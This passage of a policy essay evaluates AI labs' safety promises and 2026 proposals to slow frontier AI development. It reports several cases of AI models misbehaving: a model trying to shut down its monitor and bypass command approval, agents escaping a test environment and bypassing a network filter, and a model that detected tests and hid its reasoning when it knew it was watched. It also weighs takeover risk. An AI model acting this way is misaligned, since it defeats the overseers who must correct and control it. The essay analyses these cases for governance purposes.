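Ten months later both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, that it had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Days later Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team had never come close to getting the promised fifth of compute. OpenAI has never published its allocation records, so the case against it rests on Leike's public statement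 and on anonymous accounts that agree with it. That evidence is fairly strong, given that OpenAI could have settled the matter by disclosing how much compute the team received.

Altman replied that Leike was right, that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and that it was committed to doing it. He and Brockman then posted a longer statement about safety that didn't mention the compute. That summer five US senators asked the company whether it would honour the pledge, and Altman wrote that it was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

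This promise was looser than the one people remembered. "Safety efforts" is a broader category than research on controlling superintelligence, and could include teaching ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, which OpenAI would have had to do anyway to sell it. In OpenAI's defence, it had said in the 2023 announcement that the Superalignment team was its main bet and that it expected many other teams to contribute.

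The original wording was also ambiguous. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, a fifth of that over four years could mean 20 units every year, 5 units a year, or nothing for three years and then 20 units at the end. According to Kahn, OpenAI never specified how it would calculate the figure. On the last reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 and hasn't yet broken its promise. But few people who heard the announcement can have understood it that way, and the team that was supposed to use the compute no longer exists.

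OpenAI has since grown so much that the old pledge would now be easy to meet. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put its computing capacity, measured by power draw, at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts. Press reports in 2026 put OpenAI's new allocation to safety at 5–10% of its compute. If that means all of its compute, and the total hasn't fallen since 2025, safety now gets between 0.095 and 0.19 gigawatts, roughly two to five times that 2023 share.

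OpenAI may be giving safety work much more compute than it promised, but a much smaller share of its total than people thought it had promised. Outsiders can't confirm the amount or the share. Researchers need enough compute to run their experiments, but the share matters more for whether safety work can keep up with models that are improving because of the company's other computing.

Anthropic has recently moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, and about 100 more people are due to follow. These numbers don't show how many people remain on capability research or how long the reassigned staff will stay away from it. If most of them return when pre-training starts, Anthropic will have kept its promise but changed very little. Outsiders could check this promise, because Anthropic has already shown METR data on its headcount.

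### Reports with and without a deadline

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework covering severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which the company would consider a risk intolerable, and the company agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level.

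The deadline did some good. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had no such framework before Seoul, and all three published one in the weeks around the Paris summit. In 2025 METR, which keeps a list, counted twelve companies with published policies. Musk's company xAI had only a draft at the time of the Paris summit. It promised a final version within three months, missed that date, and published one in August. Several other signatories published no policy that met METR's criteria for the list.

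The Seoul signatories also promised to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments, except for information that would increase risk or was too commercially sensitive. This promise had no deadline and led to a dispute with Google.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It said the release was "experimental" and that it would publish a report when the model was generally available. It published a six-page summary on 16 April. In August, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments and said the release "sets a dangerous precedent". Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute.

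Google has a decent case, since the text of the commitment sets no date for a report on any particular model. Its use of the word "experimental" is harder to defend, because anyone with a free account could use the model within days of its release. The following month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said none was needed because the model wasn't at the frontier. Labs that decide for themselves what counts as a release or a frontier model can therefore choose when they have to report.

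The three-week delay was short, and there's no sign that it hurt anyone. But a safety report is mostly useful to people deciding whether to release a model or whether to rely on it, and this one came too late for the release decision.

### The promise of desks and badges

Labs were slow to keep their earlier promises of access. In November 2023 the British government announced that leading labs had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them hadn't yet given governments that access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Anthropic gave the British institute early access to a model that summer.

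Amodei's pledge of September 2026 went much further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he promised outside reviewers desks, badges, laptops and a contract that would let them publish without Anthropic's editorial control. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He gave no deadline. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights the admission behind the offer. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

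Anthropic had six METR researchers working with most of these things 33 days later. Its October update also set out four conditions that evaluators of frontier models should meet, which Infobae lists. They need the expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, for instance because the model is pretending to be aligned. They must also be financially and operationally independent of the lab, have access that includes information on how the lab trained a model and how the safeguards work, and be free to publish.

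METR is fairly independent. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the labs, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the labs give it free use of their models for its research. Anthropic also uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture's independence is more doubtful, since the two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude.

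Some security specialists thought the six-person team was far too small. Anthropic had compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that big banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. But John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the scheme the best news he'd seen all week and hoped every frontier company would copy it.

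I think both are right, depending on what the scheme is meant to do. Six good people can find serious problems, but they can't show that there are no others. Krell would like Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable, which the company hasn't promised to do.

Zvi thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full access it promised, though he doesn't accuse them of bad faith. He is right about Anthropic on at least one point, because its terms exclude details of model architecture, which some of its researchers know. The company would say that it promised METR the same access as its risk assessment teams, not its model designers. That limit is reasonable, but the "employee-like" access described in September sounded broader.

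OpenAI made the same promise but has delivered less of it so far. Its agreement with Apollo Research covers six people for four months, whereas Amodei had described ongoing access. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have now promised something similar. They joined the two labs in signing a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

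### How METR measured Anthropic's pace

METR had already begun a separate study of Anthropic when Amodei made his pledge. The terms were worse for METR than the ones it got in October. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material.

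METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on training, computing power, staff numbers and Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic also let METR have a great deal of time with two employees whom METR considered the company's best-informed researchers on the question. Anthropic withheld a few things as too sensitive even for METR to see.

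The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, by the research group Epoch AI, puts models on a single scale even if they took different tests. It assumes that a model of capability *C* will score about

σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*. Here *α* measures how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores. METR then compared how quickly the capability of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025.

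| What METR estimated | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

This would have been much harder to see from Anthropic's public models alone. The evidence includes three models that the company finished training between July and October 2026 but hadn't released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 times to 1.9. At least one of those three unreleased models was still in training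 when Amodei called for a slower pace.

The figure of 1.4 is the best reason to doubt a doubling. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations for it: Anthropic's earlier progress may have been better than its scores suggested, making some of the recent acceleration an illusion, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first explanation would weaken METR's conclusion considerably, and METR can't rule it out.

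It also lists errors that might be in the opposite direction. Some growth rates seem to have risen again very recently, and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model is in practice. But the index favours tasks whose answers a program can check, and AI may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to grade. METR staff disagreed among themselves, and most settled on two.

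METR could rule out faster growth in training compute, but showing that AI was the cause is harder. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. METR found these reports hard to interpret, for good reason. The company as a whole was clearly not moving 12 times faster. People are poor judges of how long a job would have taken without AI, and someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

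METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but it had changed its mind about this several times as it learned more.

There is some reason to think METR's expectations didn't bias its finding. Zvi says the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, had predicted that AI would speed up progress by only 15 to 30% this year.

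### What Anthropic had said about the same thing

In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

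The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would have thought the company was well below 2 when it was almost there. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and Scripps News quotes its conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Amodei's worry about who chooses what to omit applied to a report his company had published a few weeks earlier.

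In September Anthropic said that AI hadn't caused a sustained doubling of its pace. According to Zvi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. METR's number is closer to Anthropic's account than it seems. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI explains 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.7, which is between 1.5 and 2. With METR's upper figure of 3, the same calculation gives 2.1, and Anthropic's September statement would be wrong. AI also helped during the earlier period, so the true multiple is a little higher.

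Anthropic's policy sets an easier test, though, because it requires only that progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause, not that AI caused the entire doubling. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, read her colleagues' findings alongside the RSP and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion that there was very little danger of Claude Opus 4.6 automating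 research in a catastrophic way.

These reviews are the best argument for outside access. Anthropic gave outside reviewers access and twice let them publish criticism that it had argued badly or told the public too little. Few companies do that, and a lab that only wanted good publicity would have chosen a more pliable reviewer.

The public still got mostly a verdict. Anthropic heavily redacted the roughly 100-page report, removing even METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR wrote on X, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, that as a result "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its RSP.

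The October terms should allow more disclosure, because they limit redactions to a few narrow categories. Apart from anything involving architecture, the reasons for Anthropic's speed-up don't obviously fall into any of those categories. If the next report on Anthropic's pace leaves out as much as this one, the September promise will seem to mean much less.

### Scoring the companies

Two groups of researchers have tried to grade many promises at once. In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and two colleagues graded 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made to the White House, mostly in 2023. These included testing models before release, protecting the files that contain them, and reporting on their capabilities and limits. The researchers turned each commitment into a detailed checklist and gave companies credit for the items that their public conduct or documents showed they had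 done.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

Those 11 companies scored zero because the researchers found no public evidence of the protections they were looking for, which doesn't prove that the companies left their models unguarded. Some probably had good security and saw no reason to describe it to potential thieves. Others may have had very little, and both kinds would score zero. Wang and her colleagues sensibly concluded that companies that make public commitments should also disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify.

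OpenAI's first place also shows how much a lab's score depends on which promises are counted. OpenAI got 83% about a year after its Superalignment team broke up over compute, because the eight commitments didn't include its 20% compute pledge.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause, grades companies on how safe they are, whether or not they promised anything. Its staff collect evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, from current harms to plans for controlling superintelligence, using public documents and a questionnaire that companies can choose to answer. A panel of outside experts then gives each company a grade in each area, and the average on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F nothing, sets the overall grade. The edition of December 2025 gave these results:

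| Company | Grade | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.98 |

None of the labs got better than a D for existential safety, the area that covers superintelligence. Defenders of Anthropic can point out that the most safety-minded lab came first. Critics can answer that its overall grade was a C+, about a third of a grade above OpenAI's.

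Expert grades can reflect things a checklist would miss, but they depend on who is on the panel, and the institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI. They also go out of date quickly. Anthropic received its December grade while its policy still contained a commitment to pause, which the company dropped two months later.

Both exercises reward companies for publishing information, but neither easily measures whether it reached the people who needed it. Ball gives an example from Anthropic. On 1 September 2026, its researchers described a model they had deliberately trained in 80 environments where cheating was easy. They asked it to write a hard mathematical proof in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while a monitor watched. When it couldn't find an honest solution, it tried to shut down the monitor and get around the program that approves its commands. It tried to bypass its safeguards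 in 38% of sessions with one prompt and 86% with a more aggressive one, compared with 0% and 2% for the model before this training.

Ball then read the security page that Anthropic gives to Claude Code's users, which described threats from outside attackers but didn't mention that a model might attack its own safeguards. She accepts that the finding involved an experimental model and doesn't show the ordinary Claude behaving this way. Anthropic would get credit for disclosure on any scorecard, but she objects that it published the finding where researchers would read it and left it off the page its customers use.

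A company that knows the grading criteria can also write documents just to satisfy them. Zvi values the risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because they often contain details that embarrass the lab, but he doesn't see how to write requirements that xAI or Meta couldn't meet with a useless report. He thinks Anthropic's response to SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, has already shown how this might happen. Anthropic wrote a framework for the state while keeping its RSP as the policy it actually meant to follow.

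## How much time the 2026 delays bought

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026. A lab can keep to a promised delay and still lose very little time, because it usually stops one kind of work and continues the rest. How much the 2026 delays postpone dangerous AI depends mostly on the work the two labs continued.

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI slowed down in August because of the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 of its agents had escaped from a test environment in July, and roughly 95% of them were running a research model that OpenAI used internally, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. Kahn (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused training for two weeks and added security controls. The pause covered reinforcement learning on models that OpenAI meant to deploy. It delayed that training by at most two weeks, and probably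 by less if staff spent the time preparing better tasks for the models to practise on.

OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, published by 80,000 Hours, describes a pause of a few weeks, during which the company tightened security and ran more safety tests on Astra, its new model. OpenAI wrote in September that it had restarted the run on 28 August. Astra could tell that it was being tested around half the time, and it wrote down far less of its reasoning if it had learned that someone was reading. The testers reported that they couldn't judge how safe the model was, but OpenAI launched it without that answer.

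The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had bypassed a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, so the pause also restricted OpenAI's use of those models as research assistants. The wording leaves some doubt about whether training without tools could continue, and OpenAI could still use its weaker models.

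OpenAI gave no end date for the September pause. It said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Less than eight weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were on the market. Either the pause had ended by then or it had never applied to the remaining work on those two models.

### Models the labs held back

On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public that autumn, but it had released the next version by 19 November.

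Anthropic had kept Mythos from general release for about four months earlier in the year. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei announced another hold in his November essay, on the general release of new advanced models, and wrote of "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially. Tech Trenches describes the hold more narrowly, as covering some newer models until Anthropic improves the classifiers that detect misuse. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the essay.

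Holds like these do little to slow capability research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count longer holds before release as pacing, because a lab's capabilities can grow just as fast while its models are held back. Delaying a model's launch inside the company can slow research, because the researchers have to work without it. Amodei's waiting period would require that kind of delay.

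### Why a six-week delay isn't six weeks of lost progress

Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying that no particular security incident prompted the decision and that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with safety progress by January.

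Besides moving staff to safety projects, the company is using the time to do a lot of security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and begun to replace outside software with its own. It is also improving its pre-training data and reinforcement learning tasks to make models better aligned, and checking whether significant new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training.

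Some of that work could also make the next model more capable. Better data usually helps a model learn, and Anthropic can only vet new algorithms if its researchers are still inventing them. The researchers can also run smaller experiments and tune existing models, perhaps on some of the chips set aside for the big run. When pre-training starts in January, Anthropic will probably have a better training recipe than it had in November.

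A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the run takes 90 days, and algorithms improve at the rate Anthropic uses as an example in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a tripling of efficiency each year. Over 42 days they improve by a factor of

3^(42/365) ≈ 1.13.

The January run then needs only about 79 days to match what the November run would have achieved in 90, so Anthropic reaches that level 31 days late instead of 42. If the company's computing power also triples each year, the combined factor is about 1.29, the run takes 70 days, and the delay shrinks to 22 days. The 90-day figure is invented, and a lab can't always shorten a run in exact proportion to these gains. But a lab that keeps researching recovers some of the lost time, even if it doesn't intend to.

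The 14-day waiting period lets Anthropic train a new frontier model on schedule but delays its use in capability research. Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it. If Anthropic finished a new frontier model every two months, its researchers would go without the latest one about a quarter of the time.

### The AI Futures Project's estimates

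The AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, has a computer model of how AI research might speed up as AI does more of it. The group used it to estimate how far these measures would push back two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would match the best people at AI research and fully automate it. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would beat top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, and so could do nearly every white-collar job. Lifland gives these results, to which the table adds an estimate for a cap on research computing from Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*:

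| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks for SAR, 4 weeks for TED-AI |
| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months for SAR, 3.5–5 months for TED-AI |
| Capability research limited to 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

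"Takeoff" here means the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming experts at almost everything. The "intelligence explosion" is the very rapid progress the group expects once AI can do AI research.

By this estimate, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7% of the delay. The calculation above gives 22 to 31 days because it concerns one model, while the AI Futures Project is asking about much more capable systems that will come after a long series of experiments and training runs. A late start to one run holds up only part of that work. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than 2 to 3 days.

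The waiting periods cause longer delays because they apply repeatedly. Each pushes back SAR by roughly its own length and TED-AI by up to twice that. One plausible reason for the larger effect on TED-AI is that the first AI able to do all the research arrives late, and then there is another wait before anyone may use it to build its successor.

The estimates for 60–90 days depend on generous assumptions. Lifland assumes the rule is in force by January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that released many small updates might never have to wait. The estimate for 14 days also assumes Anthropic keeps the rule throughout takeoff, though Amodei has promised it only as an experiment.

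All of these figures are medians of very wide distributions, and they depend on how strongly AI speeds up AI research. A waiting period hardly slows progress if that speedup is small, and slows it more if takeoff is very fast. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is some evidence for the faster possibilities. Zvi notes that the estimate puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Lifland and his colleagues.

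Lifland's group wants AI development to go much more slowly, but he calls the 14-day period "non-negligible" and thinks it is good practice for longer ones. His low figure for the pre-training delay is therefore probably an honest reading of the model, which may itself be flawed, rather than an attempt to belittle what Anthropic has done.

### An upper bound from task length

A simpler calculation doesn't require a model of takeoff. A Fudan University summary of Anthropic's own findings gives a doubling time of about four months for the length of task that AI can complete, with length meaning the time a skilled person would need. If a lab stopped all its work for six weeks, the growth it would forgo is

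2^(42/120) ≈ 1.27.

A lab that would have had a model capable of 16-hour tasks would instead have one capable of tasks of about 12.5 hours. This is the most that Anthropic's delay could set it back, because Anthropic has stopped only one training run. If the AI Futures Project is right that the real loss is 2–3 days, the tasks would be only 1–2% shorter.

The bound changes with the doubling time. The same summary says models went from four-minute tasks in March 2024 to 12-hour tasks later, which is about seven and a half doublings. If that took roughly two years, the doubling time was nearer three months, and the factor rises to about 1.35. Fist, Khan and colleagues give slower doubling times in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity, which lead to factors of 1.15 and 1.21. A complete stop could set a lab back by more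 than the length of the stop if staff left or the work was hard to restart, but Anthropic hasn't stopped completely.

None of these factors is large. Even with a three-month doubling time, a lab that stopped completely for six weeks would reach each level of capability only six weeks later than it otherwise would have. For the pause to help much, the lab would have to spend the time on something that makes later models safer. Anthropic's best defence of its delay is therefore the security work. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) gives as one reason for slowing down an October incident in which researchers from a security start-up got inside Anthropic. A model is safer if thieves can't steal its weights, even if it is just as capable and arrives only a few days later.

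### A lost lead and a postponed danger

Amodei thinks six weeks is substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is almost half its lead. Lifland's figure of 2–3 days is an estimate about when dangerous capabilities will arrive, so it doesn't refute Amodei's view.

The lead is the gap between one lab and the next. The date of danger, for everyone else, is the day the first lab gets there. Suppose Anthropic would reach some dangerous capability *L* days before its nearest rival, and a delay pushes its own arrival back by *δ* days while the rival carries on as before. Anthropic's lead falls by *δ*. The danger is postponed only by the smaller of *δ* and *L*, since after *L* days the rival gets there anyway. If Anthropic was behind to begin with, its delay postpones nothing. Some invented cases:

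| Anthropic's lead before | Delay to its capabilities | Lead after | Danger postponed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 42 days | 48 days | 42 days |
| 30 days | 42 days | 12 days behind | 30 days |
| 30 days behind | 42 days | 72 days behind | 0 days |
| 90 days | 3 days | 87 days | 3 days |

The last row combines a three-month lead with the top of Lifland's estimate. If he is right, Anthropic has given up very little of its lead in the capabilities that matter most. It may still have lost a lot commercially, because customers will wait longer for the next model. Amodei can fairly call that a sacrifice, but it doesn't measure how much safer anyone else is. Even if Amodei is right that Anthropic has lost six weeks of its lead in capability, the world gains that time only if Anthropic was in front.

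The same distinction matters for competition with China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a passage from Amodei's September essay, in which he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she suspects the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If so, the US will never feel far enough ahead to slow down.

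Amodei's limit also assumes that Chinese labs would continue at the same speed. They may slow down, because much of their progress comes from following American labs. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and copy methods that American labs have shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the current gap at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped.

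So a six-week stop by every American lab would use up about a third of a four-month lead if Chinese labs were independent, but only about a ninth of the year they might actually need. A hold on releases might not shrink the lead at all. In ChinaTalk's example, American labs hold back each new model for an extra six months, which would also deprive Chinese labs of about six months of new models to learn from. That would preserve the lead without postponing the danger, which is the opposite of what Lifland wants from a delay.

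### Longer waiting periods

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and to let a government agency extend it substantially. Westover suggests six months. The AI Futures Project's best guess in the summer was that companies should use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

Apart from any effect on speed, a long wait gives people time to notice that something is wrong with a model before it can help with research. Researchers worry that a capable but misaligned model could sabotage safety research or quietly train its successor to share its goals. A model kept out of research for nine months couldn't do either during that time. The public would probably also get each model before the lab's own researchers could use it, so outsiders would see what it could do before it helped build the next one.

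People who disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research might still accept the same rule. Those who doubt the speedup will be large should expect the rule to have few drawbacks, and those who expect a very fast takeoff should expect it to provide more time when time is short.

Enforcement is harder because an auditor has to judge from what a model is doing whether it amounts to AI research. Exceptions for safety work make this more difficult, since so much research serves both safety and capabilities, but without them the newest models couldn't help with safety. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a lab could follow the rule on the computers auditors can see and break it on others. Enforcing even a rule that never mentions computing power therefore requires checking where all of a lab's computing power goes.

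### Limits on research computing

Larsen and Dean, who also belong to the AI Futures Project, would start with that check. A company would log every job on its chips, classify each as capability research or something else, and publish the totals after an independent auditor verified them. In their hypothetical example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research. The rest is used for misuse detection or sits idle. A 15% cap would cut this company's capability research by more than three quarters.

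Larsen and Dean count work as capability research if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also helps safety. This definition is much stricter than the one in Anthropic's waiting period, which exempts safety work. A lab couldn't evade it just by renaming a project, though Larsen and Dean admit that many cases are borderline.

The group's summer proposal instead set minimums for how a company uses its compute. At least 70% would serve outside customers and at least 25% would go to safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The company would have to publish the results and code of its safety research, with limited exceptions. This requirement is meant to solve the problem of telling the two kinds of research apart, because a lab that passed off capability work as safety work would have to give its competitors results it had paid for.

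Companies could also get around these limits by generating training data before the rule took effect, or by having an outside firm produce it as a "customer" and then buying it. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban labs from buying AI-generated data and from training on what their customers do.

The group itself points out a more basic weakness of a cap. A fixed share of compute gains most of its extra time early, while models are still relatively weak. The time would be more valuable later, when the danger is greater and the models are good enough to help with safety research. Larsen and Dean think their year's delay is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

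### Thresholds and safety cases

Amodei also wants to stop labs from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match. A company would have to make a safety case, and if the auditors found the case unconvincing, the company would have to stop until it had dealt with their objections.

In principle, requiring safety cases is the most sensible design, because it slows a lab only when the lab's work is dangerous. It also rewards safer methods. If a lab catches a model trying to influence the training of its successor, the lab can be required to withdraw the model under a safety case, whereas a cap on compute would let the lab carry on slowly. In the summer, the AI Futures Project called a system of this kind its best guess at the ideal.

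The group gave an example of how it might work, with numbers it chose only for illustration. A takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending with AI in control. Regulation brings that down to 40%. With three frontier companies, the 60% chance of avoiding disaster has to cover 54 company-months of risk, so each company may run a monthly risk of

1 − 0.6^(1/54) ≈ 0.9%,

or roughly 1%. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. The group acknowledges that its threshold is enormously high by comparison and that companies might still struggle to meet it.

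In a November post on the same group's blog, Westover argues that safety cases are the wrong way to slow down now. Nobody knows how to show, even in theory, that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgements under pressure from companies, and he expects they would approve many dangerous models. OpenAI's release of Astra despite its testers' doubts supports his view.

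He also thinks this method would slow labs too late. A lab just short of a threshold might already have a model, or the recipe for one, that a spy could steal and develop further. The lab might also avoid giving its models difficult tests in case they misbehaved. And other countries have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop once things get dangerous, while a company that slows down today has already given something up. Judged by credibility, Anthropic's six weeks are worth more than the 2–3 days suggest.

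Fist and colleagues, from the Institute for Progress, combine the two approaches. They would set thresholds for when automated research becomes severely dangerous, and push any lab that crossed one to move resources away from the riskiest research. Until then, the government would only prepare. They aren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, and their plan avoids a slowdown that might turn out to be unnecessary. Westover would object that it also delays slowing down until the danger is close.

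### Perplexity thresholds

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a passage of *N* words the probabilities *p₁* to *p_N*, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*).

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and it generally falls steadily as a lab trains a larger model on more data. Regulators could pick a text that labs hadn't trained on and require permission for any model to go below a set perplexity on it.

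A perplexity threshold would account for better algorithms, which a cap on compute misses. A better algorithm lets researchers train a stronger model on the same chips, but that model would have a lower perplexity. Perplexity is also much easier to check than a safety case, provided that everyone uses the same text and counts words in the same way.

A limit based on perplexity would work best for pre-training, the stage that Anthropic has delayed. It would be much less useful for reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at long tasks without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous because of what they could do with tools, and a perplexity score measures little of that. A regulator could combine the limit with a waiting period, but would still have to decide which level of perplexity is too dangerous, and nobody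 has a good way to do so.

### When to slow down

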